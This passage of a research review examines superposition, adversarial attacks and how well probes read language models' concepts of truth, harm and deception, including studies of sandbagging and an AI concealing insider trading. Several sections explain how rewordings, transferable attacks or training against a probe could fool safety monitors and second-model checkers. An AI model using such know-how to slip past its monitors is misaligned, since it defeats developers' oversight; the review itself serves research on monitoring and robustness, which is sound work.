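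This evidence is much less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not think of any other reason why the activations of robust classifiers would be easier to rebuild, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested for one. For instance, robust training might make the activations vary less. Gorton and Lewis also could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed, as they had done with the small networks.

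The main evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured the effective number of features in a layer. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation, this number is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give an effective feature count of $F=4$, while one feature with 97% of the activation and three with 1% each give about 1.2. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce $F$. It reduced $F$ by up to 60% in classifiers with ten classes, but as much as doubled it in classifiers with two. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images in ten classes, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose by up to a factor of four in the deepest layers.

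Bereska and colleagues concluded that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping features if they don't. This could reconcile the two ResNet results, since Gorton and Lewis used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 classes. But it also makes the number of features a poor test of robustness. Extra features don't make a network less robust if they barely overlap with the directions it reads, and the count doesn't measure that overlap.

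### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

A sharper test is to predict which changes an attack will make, and Stevinson and colleagues designed a task for this. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. A program can therefore recompute the right answer after any change to the input, which is impossible when the task is to classify photographs or judge harm.

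The network computes activations $h=W_e x$ from the input $x$ and scores class $c$ as $w_c^\top h$, where $w_c$ is the direction along which it reads that class. Suppose an attacker wants the network to choose a target class $t$ instead of the source class $s$. A change $\delta$ to the input alters the difference between the two scores by $(w_t-w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. For a fixed length of $\delta$, this is greatest when

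$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

The trained networks wrote evidence for a class into the activations along almost the same direction they used to read it. The attack should therefore change the evidence for every class $c$, including bystanders, in proportion to $w_c^\top(w_t-w_s)$.

For example, three classes might lie in two dimensions, with the source class along the horizontal axis and the target along the vertical. If the third class points halfway between them, it overlaps equally with both, and the attack doesn't change the evidence for it. If it points diagonally down and to the right, the product is $-\sqrt2$, so the attack sharply reduces the evidence for the third class, which would seem pointless to someone looking only at the input.

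Stevinson and colleagues ran a standard attack, which repeatedly adjusts the input in whatever direction most increases the network's error, and compared the resulting changes with the direction given by the formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random changes scored about 0. The close match is unsurprising in a linear network, because the formula gives the direction that such an attack is designed to follow. A different attack that doesn't use gradients matched the formula less closely, scoring 0.55 in the largest networks.

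Their controls are better evidence that the overlaps cause the weakness. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. In networks with five dimensions and the same four classes per dimension, accuracy was 33.5%, so capacity matters too.

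In another control, they kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class. This suggests that a value concept might be defended by reserving a direction for it that no other feature overlaps. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) offers some support from language models, where intervening on one feature also affected the features it overlapped, and making the features more nearly orthogonal made targeted interventions more reliable. The paper leaves open whether this would also reduce vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

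The results are less consistent in real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. When an attack made one of them mistake a truck for a car, it also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses, as expected from the overlaps. Across classes other than the original and the target, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions.

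As the layer widened, accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack stayed between 11.5% and 13.8%. If overlap between the classes were the main cause of the weakness, the wider classifiers should have been much harder to attack. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial weakness is more than a lack of capacity. Removing most of the overlap in the last layer did not make these classifiers robust. Features may still have overlapped in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or the attacks may have exploited something other than superposition.

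Wide layers can also behave like narrow ones. When Stevinson and colleagues trained without a narrow layer but with a stronger penalty on large weights, the activations in a 384-dimensional layer varied mainly along 6 dimensions instead of 29. The correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Because penalizing large weights is routine, a developer could increase the overlap without intending to.

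### Attacks that work on more than one model

Researchers have long known that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Superposition offers an explanation, because the best attack depends only on the overlaps. If a second network has the same directions as the first, but rotated together by a matrix $Q$, then

$$(QW_e)^\top(Qw_t-Qw_s)=W_e^\top Q^\top Q(w_t-w_s)=W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

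The rotation cancels out, so the same change to the input is the best attack on both.

Whether two networks have similar overlaps depends on their data. When two features often occur together, training pushes the network to keep them from interfering, so patterns of co-occurrence limit how it can arrange its features. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data and tested attacks built for each network on the others. The similarity figures below are for 6 classes in 2 dimensions.

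| How features occur together | Similarity of the networks' overlaps | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| In one pattern covering all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

So two models that learn the same concepts from similar data can also learn the same weaknesses. The transfer rates quantify the earlier worry about having a second model check every plan the first approves. If a planner has found plans that fool the first model, the second catches 95% of them at the lowest transfer rate but only 2% at the highest.

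To transfer from one model to another, an attack has to change something that both models take as input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that compute exactly the same function but whose activations differ by a random rotation. Any change to the input affects both equally. But a vector added directly to the activations, chosen to do the most damage to the first network, is as likely to help the second as to harm it. With $H$ dimensions, the average size of its effect on the second, whether helpful or harmful, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the first, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions.

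In experiments with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, changes to the images worked almost as well on the other networks as on the original one, while changes to the activations rarely transferred. A vector that disables one model's harm concept is therefore unlikely to disable another's, but a plan that exploits an overlap between concept directions might fool both models, since both receive the same plan as input.

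There is some evidence that more capable models have less similar geometries. When Stevinson and colleagues repeated their image experiment with a classifier pretrained on more than 14 million images, it reached nearly 100% accuracy, and the classes ended up evenly spaced in an order that varied randomly between runs. They suggest that the earlier classifiers had similar geometries because they all tended to mix up the same pairs of classes. A model that makes no such errors lacks this shared pattern. Harm may differ from these image classes, because it shades into things like risk and offence, and even people disagree about the boundaries.

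### Predictive but fragile patterns

An older explanation attributes the weakness to the data rather than to how the network stores its features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary images but that a tiny change can reverse. For example, a faint texture might be a good sign of a cat in photographs but easy to add to a picture of a dog. On this account, an attacker exploits something true that the network has learned about its data.

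Their best-known experiment used images with the wrong labels. They altered each picture slightly so that a network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still clearly show a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures could classify ordinary, correctly labelled photographs well above chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify cats in ordinary photographs.

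Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain this result too. In their account, an attack on the cat readout activates many features that overlap with it, and a second network can learn from those features because they are useful in themselves. Stevinson and colleagues draw the contrast differently, since they think no feature is fragile in itself. The same feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

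The two explanations may describe parts of the same process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units, making 30 features strong and 70 weak to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. Adversarial training could therefore reduce superposition just by leaving the network fewer features to store.

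However, this design made the result hard to avoid. The weak features never exceeded 0.2 and the strong ones reached 6, so an attack with 10% of a typical input's length could change the input by roughly 1. That is several times a weak feature's whole range, so the weak features carry almost no usable information under such an attack. The networks also had to reconstruct their inputs, not classify them, so there were no labels for the weak features to help predict. Elimadi's result shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not how much each contributes in a real classifier.

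The two explanations suggest different remedies for a value concept. If a harm concept fails because other features overlap with it, a wider layer or a direction reserved for it should help. If it fails because the model learned to rely on alarming vocabulary, which predicts harm well in ordinary requests, reducing the overlap won't help. Developers would need training examples in which harmless requests use alarming vocabulary and harmful ones don't.

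### From image classes to value concepts

Language models do have superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found it in strong form in four families of open models. They also found that squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to a layer's width. But the power of the indirect route depends on the number of features per dimension, so greater width alone doesn't guarantee that larger models will outgrow the problem. If a model becomes twice as wide and stores twice as many features, each overlap shrinks but there are twice as many to exploit. Stevinson and colleagues expect the number of features to grow with model size, since sparse autoencoders need larger dictionaries for larger models.

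An attacker also has much less control over a language model than over a toy network. In the toy experiments, each number in the input is a feature or a piece of evidence for a class, and the attacker can change it by any amount. A person writing a prompt, or a planner writing a plan, has to choose whole words. There may be no text that raises sixty unrelated features by exactly 0.3 each while leaving the real harm unchanged. A search over many texts could come close, but the experiments on toy networks and images don't show how close.

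Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial weakness, not that it is necessary, and Shi and colleagues regard its importance in ordinary deep networks as unresolved. None of these attack experiments tested a concept like harm or honesty. A direct test would compare a language model with a version that differs only in keeping the harm direction at right angles to everything else. If the altered version's harm readout resisted attacks much better, superposition would be a major cause of the weakness, and developers could reduce it by changing how models store the concept. If both versions failed equally often, the weakness would more likely come from what the model had learned to count as harm.

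## What probes for truth, harm and deception show

Most of the direct evidence on how fragile concepts like honesty and harm are inside a language model comes from probes. Much of it suggests that they are fragile, because probes that work almost perfectly on one collection of prompts often fail on another. But a probe can fail either because the model's activations no longer separate true statements from false ones, or because they still do so along a direction that the probe didn't learn. The model's own concept is fragile only in the first case.

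### Fragile probes and fragile representations

Suppose every harmful prompt in a training set is a command and every harmless one is a question. A probe can then classify the whole training set correctly by detecting commands, but it will miss harmful questions even if the model represents them as harmful. If the probe fails on new prompts, the failure may therefore come from what the probe learned rather than from how the model represents harm. To find out whether the model still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, researchers have to train a new probe on the new prompts.

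The usual measure of success is AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen example of the concept a higher score than a randomly chosen counterexample, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Let $A(D\to D')$ be the AUC of a probe trained on dataset $D$ and tested on dataset $D'$. The drop from one dataset to the other has two parts:

$$A(D\to D)-A(D\to D')=\big[A(D\to D)-A(D'\to D')\big]+\big[A(D'\to D')-A(D\to D')\big]$$

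The first bracket measures how much the representation loses, and the second measures how much of what remains the old probe misses. If a probe scores 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.60 on a new one, and a probe retrained on the new dataset scores 0.90 there, the representation accounts for 0.09 of the drop and the old probe for 0.30.

Retrained probes can mislead too. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a world with two hidden quantities and fed it to a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, although the network had learned nothing. They then reversed the test and predicted the activations from the two quantities. The predictions explained 99% of the variation in a suitably trained network but only about 20% in the random one.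 A successful probe therefore shows that the information is recoverable, but not that the model treats it as important.

If a linear probe fails to find a concept, that doesn't prove the concept is absent either. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that under superposition, the boundary between having a feature and lacking it can become curved. A linear probe may then miss the feature.

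### Truth

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained their probes for every change they made to the text. They studied ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of their four datasets, True-False, contains simple statements about things like cities and animals. The other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) contain questions, each of which they joined to a right or wrong answer. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, put the words in the order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, or translated the text into French and Spanish.

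To put these changes on one scale, they measured how surprising the altered text was to each model. The perplexity of a text with tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$ is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Haller and colleagues took high perplexity as a sign that a text was unlike the training data. They checked this on a model with public training data, and versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer phrases.

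They measured truth with a linear probe, with a small neural network probe, and by asking the model whether the statement was correct and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. On the original True-False statements, all three methods gave Llama 3.1 8B an AUC of at least 0.96, but the AUC fell for all three as the text became more surprising. For the neural probe, the slope of the decline was −0.43 on True-False and −1.76 on MMLU.

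These slopes are useful mainly for comparison. If both variables were fully standardised, a slope with one predictor couldn't go below −1, and several of these do, so they don't translate directly into AUC lost. The results for three sizes of Llama on True-False were:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
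| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

The largest model's probes declined fastest, but its answers declined most slowly. Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make the representation less robust. This suggestion rests heavily on one model, though, and a version of OLMo a tenth of that model's size had a nearly identical slope of −1.45 for the neural probe. The choice of layers may also matter. For all but the smallest model, they tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, as well as the eighth from last and the last. In a model with 80 layers, this skips most of the middle.

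A flat slope can also be misleading, because a probe that starts near chance cannot get much worse. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their size comparison for this reason, as its AUC started at 0.59. The same problem might explain why the linear probe's slope for the smaller Gemma model was zero on all four datasets. On MMLU, neither Gemma model showed a clear decline by any of the three methods, so the paper's summary makes the result sound more uniform than it is.

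Earlier researchers had found that truth probes fail on negated statements. Haller and colleagues' retrained probes did as well on these as on the originals, so the earlier failure came from the probes and not from the representation. Translation lowered AUC sharply even though it barely raised perplexity. Some of the losses may come from the alterations themselves, since a machine translation can be wrong, and a typo in a city's name can make a statement impossible to judge.

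When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, AUC was higher but declined at least as steeply as on the full set, so the representation was no more robust for questions the model got right. Topics with more familiar wording were not more robust either. Some of the steepest declines were in topics with very long questions, such as world history. The two topics with "moral" in their names started with lower AUCs, 0.74 for moral disputes and 0.72 for moral scenarios, compared with 0.91 for marketing.

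Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, left the wording alone and changed what counted as true. They gave 21 models statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Some were neither true nor false, because they concerned fictional places like Bikini Bottom or newly invented ones like Norminsk. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled some of the made-up statements as true and trained it again. If $B_0$ is the set of real truths that the first probe accepted and $B$ the set that the second accepted, the retraction rate is

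$$\frac{|B_0\setminus B|}{|B_0|}$$

It stayed below 8% in every domain, and below 2% for cities. Dies and colleagues then put 100 of the made-up statements into a prompt, followed by a question about a real one. The typical model stopped agreeing with about half of the true statements about cities when the prompt contained invented places, and with 27% when it contained places from fiction.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Relabelling doesn't change the activations of real statements, so the low rates show only that the boundary around real truths hardly depends on how one classifies made-up claims. A prompt full of invented cities does change those activations, and it may also lead the model to treat the exercise as a trick. Dies and colleagues also counted the answer "neither true nor false" as a withdrawal.

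Without retraining, probes give mixed results on reworded text. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that an honesty direction had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on its original questions but only 0.52–0.59 on paraphrases of similar questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that, within the directions that best separated right answers from wrong ones, an answer's correctness accounted for about 17 times as much variation as its phrasing. But its paraphrases were much milder, since they only added openings such as "Simply put" to the same answer.

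Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such disagreements in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. For ethics, the "true" statements described acceptable conduct, such as giving a jury correct information. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Encouragingly, a probe trained on facts about triangles can also separate right conduct from wrong, but it may be detecting something vaguer, such as whether a statement is the expected thing to say.

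The same probes did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. But when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did well on all of them, including sycophancy. So a general direction existed, but training on narrower sets had not found it. The narrow probes also failed when a prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. In that test, the labels counted true statements as lies, so even a perfect detector of factual truth would have failed.

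Ying and colleagues found that they could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction $w_A$ with the direction $w_B$ of a probe trained on the new domain. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the new activations, the comparison is

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and the two probes are $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Weighting each axis by its variance raises the similarity to 0.83, because the probes agree on the axis where the activations vary most. This weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, so it predicts transfer well. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer much less well, so truth directions can look unrelated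 by that measure and still classify statements in much the same way.

Chat training seems to make a model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

### Harm

Harm probes can fail even more badly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and found accuracies above 98% on prompts from the datasets used for training. On other datasets, the probes classified most prompts as harmless, so accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on harmful prompts but by only 4 to 21 points on harmless ones.

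A very low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a probe's scores are useless. One probe, for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, classified all the harmful prompts in a collection called HarmBench as harmless, along with 89.8% of the harmless prompts in another called Dolly. These prompts all scored below the threshold, and the AUC between the two collections could be anything from 0 to 0.90, depending on their order. If it was near 0.90, a lower threshold would correct most of the errors.

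Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original datasets, so a probe could do well there without detecting harm. They then had a language model make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of the new prompts as harmless, but 83–100% after a further rewrite changed their form. The probes also classified 40–80% of innocent requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", as harmful.

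These controls are good evidence that the probes relied on form and vocabulary. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5–100% of them correctly. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm but the probes do not use that understanding.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test leaves two gaps. First, the models judged the original prompts, which can also be classified by counting words, not the rewritten ones. Second, a model may work out whether a request is harmful only when asked, and not while answering it. Wang and colleagues recorded activations without asking the models whether the prompts were harmful, and in a plot of the main directions of variation, the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites lay close together. Training a new probe to tell the bomb sentences from the bread sentences would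 be more informative, since a probe couldn't separate them by form.

More varied training data may produce a better harm direction. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learned a direction $v_l$ for each layer $l$ and measured the cosine similarity between it and a prompt's activations $h_l$:

$$p_l=\frac{h_l^\top v_l}{\|h_l\|\,\|v_l\|}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, scores for harmful prompts started near zero, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended at about 0.4 or higher. Scores for harmless prompts showed no such rise. The paper reports the same pattern in four model families and across many paraphrases and categories of harm. This is evidence that models represent more than the form of a request, although the typical pattern can be stable even when there are many individual errors.

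### Deception

Researchers usually train deception probes on examples of a model that has been instructed to lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, gave Gemma 3 models of four sizes 1,000 factual questions with instructions to answer either honestly or falsely. The probes' AUC was at least 0.998 at every size. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot, Shakespeare and a sarcastic speaker. The average AUC fell to 0.65 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.76 for 4 billion, 0.61 for 12 billion and 0.49, about chance, for 27 billion.

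Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes the superficial cues that the probe had learned. He also trained new probes on ordinary answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. Their average AUC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar concludes that the collapse was due entirely to narrow training data.

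For the largest model, Kumar also switched from layer 27 activations to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without any extra styles averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 in the earlier experiment. Adding styles raised the average by only about 0.06, so most of the recovery came without them. The model had kept information that distinguished the two kinds of answer, but the choice of layer affected how well the probe detected it at least as much as the training data did.

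The information may not be about deception. In 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had been told to deceive but answered correctly, because it either disobeyed or failed. The probe detected these cases just as well as actual lies, so it may have been detecting the instruction to deceive, which would be absent if a model deceived without being told to.

Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. At 27 billion parameters, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, so far below 0.5 that reversing its classifications would have worked quite well. Kumar also rejects the idea that deception corresponds to a single direction, because the direction of greatest variation had an AUC of only 0.61–0.80. But every linear probe uses a single direction, including those that scored at least 0.998. The poor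 transfer is better evidence against one direction shared by all kinds of deception, though it isn't decisive, as Ying and colleagues' jointly trained truth probe showed.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured how much of a transfer failure is due to the probe. They trained a probe in Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other scenarios. Two involved an AI concealing insider trading, and the third involved sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They also trained probes on each new scenario.

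| New scenario | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the new scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (report) | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading (confirm) | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars tested whether the role-play data could have revealed the information in the activations that the role-play probe had missed. They broke the activations into principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and used examples from each new scenario to select the most useful ones. They still learned the probe's weights from role-play alone. With an average of 8 to 15 components, the AUC rose to about 0.93 for the first insider-trading scenario and 0.83 for sandbagging. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that generalised, but ordinary training had mixed it with surface cues.

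Finding that direction without examples of the new scenario was harder. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component and choose the ones likely to generalise. This closed 78% of the gap for the first insider-trading scenario but only 25% for sandbagging.

### One-word attacks on a readout

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the changes in advance rather than searching for the most damaging inputs. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the single-token changes to a prompt that would most alter which features were active in a sparse autoencoder. They could usually replace most of the active features. Yet a linear probe that detected harm directly from the model's activations missed at most 2.3 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than it did without the changes.

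A readout can change this much because it turns small differences into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose three features have strengths of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and the autoencoder keeps the strongest two. Raising the third by 0.02 changes which features are on the list, although the activations have hardly changed. Even replacing a word with a synonym, without any search, changed about 30% of the list.

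The attack targeted the autoencoder, so it doesn't show how well the harm probe would resist a direct attack. Kumar notes that other researchers have used adversarial suffixes to cut the share of cases that probes catch to nearly zero. Training a model against a probe is an even stronger search for ways to evade it.

The studies divide as follows:

| Study | What changed | Kind of test | Implication for the model's own concept |
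|---|---|---|---|
| Haller and colleagues | Typos, word order, language | Distributional | Truth becomes harder to read, and the model's answers get worse |
| Dies and colleagues | Labels, or statements in the prompt | Distributional | The boundary is stable, but context sways answers |
| *Linear Separability* | Wording of questions | Distributional | Unclear without retraining |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Opening phrases | Distributional | Stable under mild changes |
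| Ying and colleagues | Kind of truth or lie | Distributional | A general direction exists, but the model may not use it |
| Wang and colleagues | Datasets, harmless rewrites | Distributional, partly aimed at a suspected weakness | Probably better than the probes suggest |
| *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* | Kind of harm, wording | Distributional | Similar pattern across prompts and models |
| Kumar | Style of answer | Distributional | Information survives, but may concern the instruction |
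| Yoo and Skapars | Scenario | Distributional | Information survives |
| Li and colleagues | One token | Adversarial, against the autoencoder; synonyms distributional | Harm remains readable |

A probe that passes a distributional test can still fail against a search, for the same reason as with the rare flawed plans discussed earlier. If a deception probe has an AUC of 0.98, about what Kumar's best probes achieved on unseen styles, a random deceptive answer has a 2% chance of scoring below a random honest one. If a model could try 50 rewordings of a lie, and each had an independent 2% chance of scoring below a given honest answer, at least one would succeed with probability $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Developers who use probes as monitors face this problem even if the model's own concept is sound.

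### Which readout the model uses

The inheritance argument depends on how the model's own later layers read out a concept such as harm. Those layers learned from far more varied text than any of these probes, so they are less likely to confuse harm with the form of a command. When a probe trained on a few hundred prompts fails and a retrained one succeeds, the failure is weak evidence about the model's values.

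Refusal may be an exception. Developers usually teach it after a model has learned most of its concepts, and with much less data. The link from harm to refusal, which Zhao and colleagues found has its own direction, could therefore depend on the same surface patterns as a narrow probe. Models' behaviour somewhat supports this. The request about the Python process comes from a set of prompts that researchers wrote to catch models refusing harmless requests, and the past-tense and Zulu jailbreaks changed only the form of a request.

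Haller and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence here that the concept itself weakens on unfamiliar text, because both the retrained probes and the models' own answers got worse. But their study tested only truth, not harm or deception. The 70-billion-parameter model's answers also held up better than its probes, so the probes may have understated how much of the concept the model could still use. All the models in these studies are much less capable than the best current ones.

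Even a probe that generalises well may not measure what guides the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along several truth directions while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but the general direction, which detected truth in every domain, slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower ones, and that only the narrow ones affect what the model does. If so, a developer could have a reliable detector of falsehood for a model whose own honesty depends on several narrow concepts, any of which might fail separately.

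## Whether the concept fails or its link to action: intervention studies

A safety-trained model that gives a harmful answer may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Probes can't settle which happened, so researchers have changed models' activations, weights and training, and measured the effects on recognition and behaviour separately.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

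A chat model receives the user's instruction inside a template that puts a few fixed formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last formatting token, in two Llama models and one Qwen model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The model has access to the whole instruction at both tokens, so either could carry the same information.

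At each position, they applied the score described earlier, comparing an instruction's activations $h$ with the average $\mu$ for harmful instructions that the model refused and the average for harmless ones that it accepted:

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

The two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes. These fell on opposite sides at the two positions:

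| Mistake | Resemblance at the end of the instruction | Resemblance at the end of the formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour a few tokens later. In the older Llama model, the grouping by behaviour appeared only in the later layers.

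Subtracting one average from the other gives the harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Their cosine similarity was about 0.1 in the older Llama model, yet adding either one to harmless instructions could make the models refuse. Their effects differed on the inverted question described earlier. For harmless instructions, adding the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No", whereas adding the harm direction moved them towards "Certainly". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harm direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

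The comparison is flawed because the two tests differ in where the steering took place as well as in its direction. Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole input because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. The harm direction's effect on the answers doesn't depend on this comparison.

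When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful instructions, the models' behaviour changed but their internal harm scores hardly moved. This may not hold for every kind of training. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found that explicit harm judgements collapsed after supervised fine-tuning but persisted after reinforcement learning, although both methods produced about equally compliant models. The two findings are compatible if a model can keep an internal harm signal while losing the ability to report it.

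### How a good concept can produce a bad action

A simple model shows what these results would mean for a goal. Let $a$ be the harm readout, let $g$ be the strength of the link from harm to refusal, and let $b$ be the effect of everything else about the input on refusal. The model refuses when

$$g\,a+b>t$$

Suppose $g=1$ and the threshold $t$ is 0.5. The model refuses a harmful request with $a=0.9$ and $b=0$. If the wording lowers $b$ to −0.6, the total falls to 0.3 and the model complies, although its harm readout is unchanged. Even a perfect readout of 1 would raise the total only to 0.4. The model also refuses a harmless request with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$, because the total is 0.7.

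The link from concept to action can therefore fail even when the concept is right. In the earlier formula for the share of inputs on which a system acts well, $c\,l+(1-c)\,r$, the link's reliability is $l$. If the concept is right 99% of the time, the link works 70% of the time, and nothing else produces good behaviour, the system acts well on about 69% of inputs. A perfect concept would raise this to 70%, while a link that worked 95% of the time would raise it to 94%.

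An adversary can also target either the concept or its link to action. If a search has a 20% chance of finding a concept failure and, independently, a 50% chance of finding a link failure, it has a 60% chance of finding at least one. If the concept could not be broken, the search would still have a 50% chance of success.

The low similarity between the two directions is only weak evidence that the link is fragile, because a layer can read harm along one direction and write refusal along an orthogonal one while $g$ remains large. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the internal change accompanying refusal in a multilingual model was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction at every layer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found little similarity between directions for harm and for an attack's success or failure. The multilingual model's uneven refusal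 across languages is stronger evidence. It detected harm in a part of the network shared across languages, so the link, and not just the concept, can depend on the form of the input.

### Ordinary changes that weaken the link

Developers can unintentionally damage the link between a model's concept of harm and its actions. *DataShield* (2026) examined models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Harmful and harmless prompts were still clearly separable in the activations, and the internal harm scores had even risen. The paper attributes the loss of safety to a greater tendency to comply.

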